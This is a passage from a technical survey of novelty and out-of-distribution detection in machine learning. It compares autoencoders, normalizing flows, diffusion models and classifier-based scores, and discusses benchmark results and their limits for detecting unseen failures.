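An autoencoder that can reproduce the whole join accepts abnormal mixtures such as (1, 1), which Yamaç and colleagues call *join blindness*. An autoencoder with too little capacity may keep mainly the shared directions and lose valid differences between groups, which they call *meet preference*. Ideally, an autoencoder would reproduce only the union, but Yamaç and colleagues prove that no linear autoencoder can do this unless the union is itself a linear space.

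Meet preference can arise because a shared direction varies across all the data, while a direction specific to one group varies only in that group's data. Suppose a factory photographs ten products equally often. Brightness has a variance of 1 for every product, and each product also has its own feature with a variance of 9. Averaged over all the photographs, each of these features has a variance of only 9/10 = 0.9. A linear autoencoder that can keep only one direction therefore keeps brightness, even though each product varies far more in its own feature.

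On toy data with two groups and anomalies inside the join, a linear autoencoder with a two-number code had an AUROC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. Reducing the code to one number lowered the AUROC to 0.422, because errors on normal inputs rose about tenfold. A ReLU autoencoder with a two-number code had an AUROC of 1.000.

Yamaç and colleagues then repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment with 4s, 5s and 7s as normal data and real images of the other seven digits as novel data. The original autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.866, so it was useful despite its blind spots. Widening its code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893, apparently because the narrower code had discarded useful information about normal digits.

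### Training with perturbed inputs

To discourage join blindness, Yamaç and colleagues train the autoencoder on deliberately altered normal inputs. Let s be a normal input, s̃ an altered copy and ŝ the reconstruction of s̃. If d(a, b) is the distance between a and b, the additional loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)).

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original. The second pushes it away from the altered copy until the distance is at least α times the size of the alteration. Training also minimizes the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered inputs.

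In the two-motor example, suppose s = (1, 0), s̃ = (1, 0.5) and α = 1. A network that copies s̃ has a pull loss and a push loss of 0.5 each. A network that returns (1, 0) has a loss of zero and gives the altered input the large reconstruction error that a detector needs.

The method can also include a second autoencoder inside the first. After training the first, Yamaç and colleagues freeze it and train the second on its latent codes, again with altered copies. The second network can then reject unusual codes that the first would decode accurately.

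The table gives results for the 4, 5 and 7 experiment, averaged over several training runs.

| Autoencoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, pull only | 0.895 |
| Nine-number code, push and pull | 0.897 |
| Push and pull, with second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| The same, with a penalty that favours sparse codes | 0.928 |

The push term alone made little difference compared with the typical variation in AUROC between runs, which was 0.004 to 0.008. Combining it with the second autoencoder and the sparsity penalty gave larger gains. A second autoencoder trained without push and pull gave no improvement, and the sparsity penalty lowered the AUROC for some other choices of normal digits.

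A separate analysis shows how much the results vary around the average. It flagged an image if either its pixel error or the error in its latent code exceeded a threshold. Together, the two thresholds gave about 5% false alarms.

| Novel digit | Flagged by pixel error | Flagged by code error | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
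| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The first autoencoder reconstructed most 1s well and so missed them. The second caught many of them, often because it reconstructed them as something like a 7. Neither helped much with 9s, which differ from 4s and 7s by only a few strokes. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to measuring distance in pixels. A detector that caught nearly all the 0s and 2s would give a factory almost no warning of a new failure that, like the 9s, differed only slightly from known categories.

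Their standard benchmarks treat one class as normal and all the others as novel. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the choice of normal class.

| Data set | Plain autoencoder | Push and pull | With second autoencoder | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Clothing | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.696 |
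| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.788 |

On CIFAR-100, two methods that learn from transformed images rather than plain reconstruction did much better, at about 0.79. The new method's results probably all overestimate how well it would detect novel failures, because they depend on choices that a factory that had never seen a failure couldn't make. During each training run, Yamaç and colleagues saved the network repeatedly and kept the version that did best on validation data containing both normal images and anomalies. They also used validation data to choose α.

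The mathematical guarantee also holds only for the alterations sampled during training. If the push loss on one of these altered inputs is at most ε, its reconstruction error is at least α · d(s̃, s) − ε. In the two-motor example, training with small alterations near the origin doesn't constrain the error at (100, 100). The altered inputs serve much the same purpose as the synthetic defects engineers use to train classifiers, and in both cases real failures may not resemble them.

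Yamaç and colleagues tested this by training on clean photographs, which they altered only with artificial blur, sensor noise, resizing and compression. The test images had rain, underwater haze or motion blur made from real video, and one set had added noise. Across 16 tests, the AUROC rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.941 for the full method. For rain it rose from 0.440 to 0.958, and for underwater images from 0.295 to 0.985.

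Rain and underwater haze were new, but the clean photographs in those tests came from a different, very high-resolution collection, so the source of the photographs may explain part of the result. The full method reconstructed clean frames from a video collection about 9 decibels less accurately than the high-resolution photographs, or with roughly eight times the squared error. It reconstructed rainy images about as badly. With a threshold set on the high-resolution photographs, the detector might flag many clean video frames.

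The tests with blurred and clean versions of the same frames are more reliable, although the training alterations included blur. The full method scored 0.9996 on the strongest blur in one video collection and 0.600 on the weakest, where the plain autoencoder scored 0.727.

The same tests included a large variational autoencoder taken from an image generator, which had an AUROC of 0.035 on the strongest blur. It couldn't reproduce the fine detail in sharp photographs, and blurring removed that detail, so its squared error was roughly a ninth as large on blurred frames as on sharp ones. Reconstruction error, like density, can therefore rate simpler images as more normal than the normal data.

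### Memory, masking and checks on the latent code

Other researchers have tried to restrict what an autoencoder can reconstruct by giving it a memory of typical normal codes. The decoder receives stored codes in place of the input's own code, so it should produce something normal whatever the input was. Bouman and Heskes say this can limit reconstruction far from the training data, but also makes reconstructions of normal inputs much worse and complicates training. Blending stored codes can bring back the mixture problem. If the memory in the two-motor example holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), an equal blend reconstructs the abnormal input (0.5, 0.5) perfectly. Using a single stored code instead would lose normal variation between the examples in memory. In the comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, a memory autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.585 on CIFAR-10, below the 0.690 of their plain autoencoder, though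 the two networks may also differ in other ways.

*Masking* hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in from the rest. This discourages copying, but it doesn't train the network to distinguish complete inputs it should reject from those it should accept. In Yamaç and colleagues' digit experiment, masking alone lowered the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.881, and it also lowered the average AUROC for the three other sets of normal digits they tried. When they added masking to push and pull, the second autoencoder and the sparsity penalty, the AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.929.

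A third approach adds a *density penalty on the latent code*, so that an input gets a high score if its code is rare among normal data, even if its reconstruction is good. In the temperature example, the penalty catches the overheating machine, whose code of 100 is far outside the training range. The disagreement between sensors has an ordinary code of 0, but its large reconstruction error still gives it a high score.

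Checking both the code and the reconstruction error fails when an abnormal input has an ordinary code and a small error. Bouman and Heskes found that anomalies, such as a mixture of a 0 and a 1, can go undetected where the codes of two normal classes border each other. Measuring distance from the average code instead can be worse, because the average of two separate clusters lies in the gap between them, where there may be no normal data. In Yamaç and colleagues' comparison, a detector that models the density of the codes scored 0.544 on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing.

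Bouman and Heskes point to another solution, the *normalized autoencoder*, which treats reconstruction error as part of a probability model. Because the total probability is fixed, the model can no longer give everything a low error. But the score then depends on a density, so it has the same problems as other density scores in high dimensions.

### Reconstruction with a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow has no bottleneck, and in exact arithmetic, converting its noise vector back into an image recovers the original. On a computer, small rounding errors make the reconstruction differ from the original. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) used this difference as an anomaly score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. They reasoned that the flow has to stretch space sharply just outside the region of normal data, which magnifies rounding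 errors there. However, the inequality behind this argument gives only an upper limit on the error, so sharp stretching allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one.

The detector also penalizes atypical noise vectors. For CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector has a length of about 55.4, the square root of 3,072. Before reversing the flow, the detector shifts each vector by 50 times the square of its relative deviation from that length. A vector of length 64 moves by about 1.2 units, which makes its reconstruction worse, while a vector of typical length hardly moves.

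| Normal data | Plain autoencoder | Flow without penalty | Flow with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.662 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.460 | 0.799 | 0.974 |

These averages cover unrelated photographs, pure noise and *adversarial examples*, which are normal images altered slightly to fool a classifier. When CIFAR-10 supplied the normal images, the autoencoder's AUROC on photographs of towers was 0.078, so it usually reconstructed a tower better than a normal image.

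With Tiny ImageNet as normal data, the penalized score averaged 0.978 on the four sets of unrelated photographs, compared with 0.576 for reconstruction without the penalty and 0.986 for the typicality test alone. Typicality therefore accounted for nearly all of the detection of ordinary novel photographs. Reconstruction helped with adversarial examples whose noise vectors had normal lengths. On one kind, it scored 0.924, while typicality scored 0.519. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't help with such inputs.

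### Adding and removing noise

An engineer has to tune the width of an autoencoder's bottleneck carefully before training, but can adjust the equivalent setting in a diffusion model, the amount of noise, afterwards. The detector adds random noise to an image, uses the model to remove it and compares the result with the original. The noise hides information much as a bottleneck does, so adding more makes the reconstruction depend more on what the model learned from normal data.

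With little noise, a scratch on a nut stays visible and the model may reproduce it, while with a lot of noise the model may draw the nut without the scratch. But a lot of noise may also lead the model to change the angle or surface texture of an undamaged nut, which raises the error on normal inputs. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reconstructs each image at a range of noise levels and combines the errors, instead of relying on a single level.

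The most useful noise level depends on how the novel images differ from the normal ones. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) studies satellite images, where the two look broadly alike. Diffusion models determine an image's overall structure at high noise levels and its details at low ones, so the paper argues that the differences should appear at low noise levels. One of its scores removes the noise in a single step to save computation, and averages the error over several random draws of noise.

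Even a perfect denoiser doesn't guarantee a higher error on novel inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example, its error is lower on novel inputs, so a detector that flags high errors would rate them as less suspicious than familiar ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low errors could catch them, but it would no longer rely on the assumption that failures are harder to reconstruct.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test, comparing diffusion-based detectors on six collections of medical images. Near OOD images came from the same collection as the training images but belonged to classes left out of training, such as images showing disease when the training images were healthy. Far OOD images came from the other collections.

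One detector reconstructs each image and combines the pixel error with an error in network features. Abdi and colleagues developed the other, which adds noise to each image in five steps without reconstructing it. It records the model's noise estimates and how they change between steps, then flags images whose score is unusual compared with held-out normal images. The table gives AUROCs.

| Normal data | Reconstruction, near | Reconstruction, far | Noise path, near | Noise path, far |
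|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 0.842 | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.748 | 0.660 | 0.773 | 0.991 |
| PathMNIST | 0.834 | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.966 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.624 | 0.800 | 0.646 | 0.999 |
| Pneumonia | 0.826 | 0.728 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Covid-19 | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.893 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.937 |

Reconstruction detected far OOD images hardly better than near ones. With the skin images in DermaMNIST or the pneumonia images as normal data, it did worse on images from entirely different collections than on unseen classes from the same collection. If the model has learned general skills, such as restoring edges and smooth areas, they may work on many kinds of image. That would fit the diffusion model's success at restoring unfamiliar textures.

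The results also depended on how the detector measured error. Using only the feature error lowered the near OOD score on TissueMNIST from 0.624 to 0.443, but raised the far OOD score on the Covid-19 images from 0.682 to 0.823. An engineer without examples of failures would have no reliable way to choose between the two measures.

Abdi and colleagues ran the reconstruction detector themselves as a baseline, so a more carefully tuned version might do better. Their own method's advantage on near OOD images may also come partly from training data, because they used one model pretrained on a large medical collection for several of the tests. When they retrained the model on each collection's own normal images, the average near OOD score was 0.778, only slightly above reconstruction's 0.758, while the far OOD score was 0.983. Their method has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 55 milliseconds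 per image compared with 940 for reconstruction, which needed 100 passes through the network instead of five.

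## Detection from a classifier trained on known classes

Density models and autoencoders learn from normal data without labels. If the normal data are labeled by class, engineers can instead train a classifier and compute an anomaly score from the values it computes while classifying an input. They can also add such a detector to a classifier already in use, without retraining it.

### Output scores and feature scores

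A classifier network first turns an input x into a feature vector h. Its last layer then computes one number for each known class, called a *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features:

f_k(x) = w_k · h + b_k.

The *softmax* function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / [exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)].

*Output scores* use the logits or probabilities, and *feature scores* use h.

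| Score | Family | Formula (higher means more unusual) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output | 1 − max p_k(x) |
| Maximum logit | Output | −max f_k(x) |
| Energy | Output | −log [exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)] |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature | the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over the classes c |
| Nearest neighbours | Feature | distance from h to the k-th closest training feature vector |

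Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the softmax score as a simple baseline in 2016, and researchers still compare new detectors with it. An invented example with the classes cat, dog and truck shows that the output scores can disagree.

| Image | Logits | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10, 2, 1 | 0.0005 | −10 | −10.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 5, −3, −4 | 0.0005 | −5 | −5.0 |
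| Cat beside a dog | 10, 10, 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −10.7 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the softmax score is the same for the unfamiliar object and the ordinary cat. It ranks the picture of two familiar animals as the most unusual. The maximum-logit and energy scores rank the unfamiliar object as the most unusual. These two scores usually behave alike because the energy score equals the maximum-logit score plus the logarithm of the largest probability.

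In the Mahalanobis formula, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how features vary within classes. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of one unit adds 1 to the score if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. With k = 1, the detector accepts every input whose feature vector is within τ of a training example's feature vector.

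Feature scores can take much longer to compute than output scores. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) timed several detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. An output score took 0.59 milliseconds per image, including the classifier's own computation, while a recent variant of the Mahalanobis score took 64.66 milliseconds.

An output score roughly measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. A feature score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Neither score measures novelty itself, as Li and colleagues point out.

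### Differences that a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of new ones correctly. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect photographs of dogs, which weren't in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. The feature vectors of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur or faces, which dogs also have.

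The last layer computes the logits from the features, so output scores can't recover a difference that the features lack. A network can also mistake a new class for a known one when the two don't look alike to a person. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about as high as for real trucks.

To find out how much useful information larger classifiers retain, Li and colleagues built an *oracle*, a linear classifier trained on the feature vectors of both normal and novel images, then tested on other images from the same collections. A real detector would not have these novel images to train on. With four ImageNet classifiers, even the oracle could not clearly separate normal images from the more difficult novel ones.

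They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear rule might separate feature vectors that a linear one can't. The gap is better read as an estimate of how much the features overlap.

### Relevant differences among irrelevant features

A detector can also fail when the features do contain the relevant difference. Suppose a network computes 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal inputs, and a new kind of failure shifts one of them by 3. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 0.97 when computed from that feature alone, but only about 0.67 when computed from all 100, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift. But a detector that used only one feature would miss failures that affected only the others.

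Li and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the detector's features with hindsight. They found the main directions of variation across normal and novel images together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For vision transformers, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another, the choice of directions explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

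The best directions depended on the novel images. With one vision transformer, choosing directions to detect one collection of novel images worsened detection of two others. An engineer who has only normal data therefore can't reliably choose them.

Combining the two families of scores, by adding a standardized Mahalanobis score to a standardized softmax score, helped some models detect photographs of textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist's plants and animals.

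### Confidence on ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Images of known classes can also make a classifier unsure. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues found that output scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Classifiers can also be confident about novel images. For pictures of striped textures, output scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three collections of novel images, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%. All four scores did better than guessing, which would miss 95%.

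Results on text were worse. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false alarm rate, output scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so they don't need to be flagged if the classifier labels them correctly. On pairs adapted from a question-answering task, which are a better test of novelty, the scores missed 83% to 88%.

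### Disagreement between plausible models

Bayesian methods consider many sets of network weights that fit the training data, and *ensembles* approximate this by training several networks. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction has two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I(Y; Θ),

where H is entropy, p is a network's predicted probabilities, Y is the label and Θ is the weights. The average of H(p) is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The remaining term is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are right.

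Suppose two networks trained on cats and dogs classify a picture of a fox. If one gives "cat" a probability of 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the averaged prediction is 50–50 and its uncertainty is entirely epistemic. If each network gives both labels 50%, the average is the same but its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Researchers hope that the networks' predictions will differ more on inputs far from the training data.

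This works less well as the amount of normal training data grows. The data narrow the range of plausible weights, so the plausible networks become more alike and may all confidently label the fox a dog. With unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear, even though foxes would still be absent from the training classes. Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detection as its training set grew, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier.

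This argument has an exception. If a feature is always zero in normal data, its weight in a Bayesian linear layer stays as uncertain as it was before training, so an input that activates the feature can still cause disagreement. But this requires the network to compute a feature that responds to the novelty, and the airplane, cat and truck classifier did not compute one for dogs.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

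A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of classes needs many more features than one trained on three, so it is more likely to have a feature that also distinguishes a new class. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. They tested 54 models with nine types of architecture and six pretraining methods, and found that more accurate classifiers generally had a better softmax AUROC. Among models with an accuracy of about 75% or more, the pretraining data made a larger difference.

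Some of the best results may overstate how well these models detect new classes. The strongest models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes and about 20,000 others. The "new" test classes also came from ImageNet-21K, so the models had already learned from examples of them. Such pretraining would help a factory if it covered the right defects, but those defects would no longer be new to the model.

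The largest model tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with this model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from ImageNet, was more than 0.05 below 1. Li and colleagues report this gap as "over 5% irreducible error", but it is not a miss rate. At a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax score missed 56% of the novel images with this model, and the maximum logit missed 45%. With ResNet-18, a much smaller network, they missed 83% and 85% respectively.

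These results weaken the case against classifiers, at least for large models. An oracle AUROC near 0.95 means the features contain most of the information needed for detection. But the best of six practical detectors always did worse than the oracle, and choosing features with hindsight closed much of the gap. So larger models do not solve the problem of deciding which features matter before any failures have occurred.

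### Near and far test sets

The miss rate also depends heavily on the novel images used for testing. Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 detectors on the near and far ImageNet tests in the OpenOOD benchmark. One was their own Vendi Novelty Score, which measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the known classes. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over three classifiers.

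| Novel images | Group | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis variant | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | Near | 80.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 65.1% | 62.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 41.1% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Textures | Far | 59.4% | 27.5% | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 51.9% | 47.2% | 32.2% | 28.6% |

The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the 12 detectors on textures but worse than the softmax score on SSB-Hard, a difference that an average over the five collections would hide. Results for the same detector can also differ between studies. Li and colleagues report a softmax miss rate of about 70% on iNaturalist with ResNet-50, compared with the 41.1% average here, so figures from different test set-ups are not safe to compare.

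*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) replaced the two groups with near, middle and far groups, using distances computed by a separate image-and-text model. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, the energy and maximum logit scores tended to do best on near images, while scores based on the geometry of the features were more competitive on distant ones. For vision transformers, the leading detectors often measured how poorly the features could be reconstructed from a small set of directions.

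They also tried to choose detectors without any novel data, by measuring how tightly a classifier's features cluster by class. Rules learned from one type of convolutional network worked well on another. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. They warn that their distance measure may also be less suitable for industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part.

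### Separating new classes from new appearances

Images of new classes often differ from the training images in other ways too, such as how they were found, cropped or lit. A detector can get a high score by responding to those differences. To reduce this problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes. The images in ImageNet-21K were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet itself.

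They removed classes that contain an ImageNet class or belong to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ImageNet's "ice cream". They also removed all organisms, because the category tree treats them inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to avoid pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violins and violas, and six more hours checking for mislabelled images.

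The next table gives AUROCs for seven of the nine detectors tested, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns compare new classes with ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, the normal images are sketches of known ImageNet classes, and the detector should rank photographs of new classes as more unusual than the sketches.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
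|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH-B, which removes an image's small feature values and sets all the others to the same positive number, improved on softmax by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beat softmax on ImageNet-OOD by more than 0.009. The more recent OpenOOD results are similar. On SSB-Hard, which also takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, the best detector still had a miss rate of 76.1%, compared with 80.6% for softmax.

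The sketches show how strongly these detectors respond to appearance. The nearest-neighbour score ranked a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class about 74% of the time. Softmax did so about 54% of the time. Even a small change to a photograph of a known class could change its score. The detector ViM, which combines features and logits, rated a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the ostrich, that figure fell to 61.6%, although the classifier still recognized it with 98% confidence.

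Part of this response doesn't depend on training. With random weights, the detectors tended to rate blurred ImageNet photographs as more unusual than the originals and noisy ones as less unusual. They detected ImageNet-OOD images at about chance level. The network had learned nothing about normal images, so the architecture and simple image statistics must have produced the differences for blur and noise.

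Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on the task. A wildlife classifier should accept a zoomed-in photo of an ostrich. In a factory, a detector that responds to appearance may catch scratches, but it may also flag undamaged nuts when the lighting changes.

The poor Mahalanobis results are partly due to differences in the length of the feature vectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a version that first rescales every feature vector to the same length was the best detector in 34% of their ImageNet comparisons, while the original was best in 6%.

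### Novel inputs and misclassified ones

ImageNet-OOD also shows that a detector can be better at finding new classes but worse at finding failures. The maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax for separating all images from known classes from those of new classes. But softmax was better at separating correctly classified images from both misclassified and novel ones, scoring 0.869 compared with 0.841 for the maximum logit.

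The maximum logit hardly changed the ranking of the new classes. It improved on softmax mainly by giving misclassified normal images lower novelty scores. This raises the AUROC for novelty, because those images count as normal, but an operator who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes would want them flagged.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the same conflict across 56 ImageNet classifiers. Softmax had an average AUROC of 0.907 at separating novel images from correctly classified ones, but only 0.677 at separating them from misclassified ones. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers with those of the training data, scored 0.897 on both. But it was no better than guessing at telling correct classifications from wrong ones, so it couldn't replace a detector for ordinary mistakes.

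### Does a better classifier detect more?

In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues argued that open-set recognition requires only a good classifier of known classes. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at recognizing inputs from unknown ones. If this held generally, engineers could improve detection just by improving accuracy on known classes, which they can measure without examples of the failures they want to detect.

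Krumpl and colleagues point out that the earlier evidence came from models that differed in architecture and size, either of which could affect both accuracy and detection. They therefore used 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. They tested 21 detectors on eight collections of novel images.

Detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 training method. Above that, it declined slightly (−0.08), and the correlation over all the models was only 0.04. Most of the low-accuracy models had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses deliberately altered images to make a classifier harder to fool, so these results don't show that every method of raising low accuracy would improve detection.

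Some training methods raise accuracy by blending images and, in the same proportions, their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods can compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between normal and novel images. Detectors that rely on unusually large feature values or logits then lose much of their signal.

This can be consistent with the benefits of pretraining. Learning from more kinds of images can add features that help with new classes, while blending training images may improve accuracy without adding such features. A more accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily better at detecting new classes.

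The combination of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. SCALE, a detector that rescales feature values, had the best average rank but varied widely between models. GRAM ranked second and was more consistent. These rankings may favour detectors with adjustable settings, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned those settings on a mixture of normal and novel images. The main experiments also cover only one architecture, though a preliminary test on vision transformers supported the main findings.

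### Missing familiar features

Output scores often work despite these problems. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that this is because the detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The paper takes the maximum logit as the standard method.

Suppose a classifier has features for fur, wheels and wings, and each known class has a logit equal to one of them. An ordinary cat has features (10, 0, 0), so its maximum-logit score is −10. An unfamiliar tool might have features (1, 1, 0) and a score of −1. The detector has no feature that represents the tool, but it flags the tool because none of the familiar features is strong.

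The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. If the tool lies beside the cat, the fur feature can stay at 10 and the score at −10, so the detector misses the tool. If fog hides most of the cat and lowers its fur feature to 4, the score rises to −4 and may cause a false alarm, even though the cat belongs to a known class.

Several results fit this account. Dogs activated the features that a classifier had learned for cats, and the detector missed the dogs. Sketches of known classes may lack the colours and textures that their classifiers learned from photographs, which would explain their high scores. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake new classes for the known ones they closely resemble. But none of these results isolates the cause. The sketches also had high feature scores, which can rise when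 a feature is unusually strong as well as when it is weak.

Feature scores can still miss additions such as a strand of wire stuck to a sound nut, which leaves the nut's shape and surface mostly visible. A classifier trained only to distinguish nuts, screws and washers may have no feature that responds to wire, so its logits and feature vector may barely change. A shadow across half of a nut could change both more, even though the nut is sound.

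## Training on known or synthetic failures

Engineers can add known or synthetic failures to a classifier's training data. Learning to separate these failures from normal inputs favors features that respond to defects, and engineers hope the classifier will also flag other kinds of failure.

### What the classifier learns

Suppose a share s of the training examples is normal, with density p, and the rest are failures with density q. Let g(x) be the probability of failure that the classifier gives to input x. Training usually minimizes the average of −log g(x) over failures and −log [1 − g(x)] over normal inputs. The contribution from inputs near x is proportional to

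−s p(x) log [1 − g(x)] − (1 − s) q(x) log g(x).

This is smallest when

g(x) = (1 − s)q(x) / [s p(x) + (1 − s)q(x)].

In terms of odds, this becomes

log [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] = log [q(x)/p(x)] + log [(1 − s)/s].

The last term is the same for every input, so the classifier ranks inputs by the density ratio q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best possible score for detecting failures from q. For failures with a different density r, the best score would be r(x)/p(x), but the training data contain no information about r.

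The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. If p and q are both close to zero at x, a real training set has no examples nearby, and the classifier's output there barely affects the training loss. That output is an extrapolation, which depends on the kinds of function the classifier can compute.

For example, suppose a machine has one sensor. Its readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 when the machine is working, and one with mean 4 and variance 1 during a known failure. With equal numbers of both in training, the log odds of failure are

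x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8.

The boundary is at x = 2, where the classifier catches 97.7% of known failures with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. A novel failure might produce a reading of −4, which is as far from the normal average as a typical known failure. The log odds are −24, so the classifier labels the reading normal at odds of about 26 billion to 1, because readings of −4 are very rare in normal data but far rarer among the known failures.

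The correct density ratio can also depend on details that don't show up in the training data. If the known failures had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the ideal classifier would label a reading of −5 a failure at odds of about 5 to 1, rather than normal with log odds of 28. Even then, only about three known failures in a million would fall below −5, so an ordinary training set would have no examples there.

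*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of this problem. If all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, a classifier can label a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as healthy.

### Classification against a reference distribution

One solution is to replace the known failures with random noise spread evenly over all possible readings. If readings can run from −10 to 10, the noise has a density of 0.05. The density of normal readings at −4 is about 0.000134, so the classifier now flags −4 at odds of about 374 to 1. It accepts only readings between about −2.04 and 2.04.

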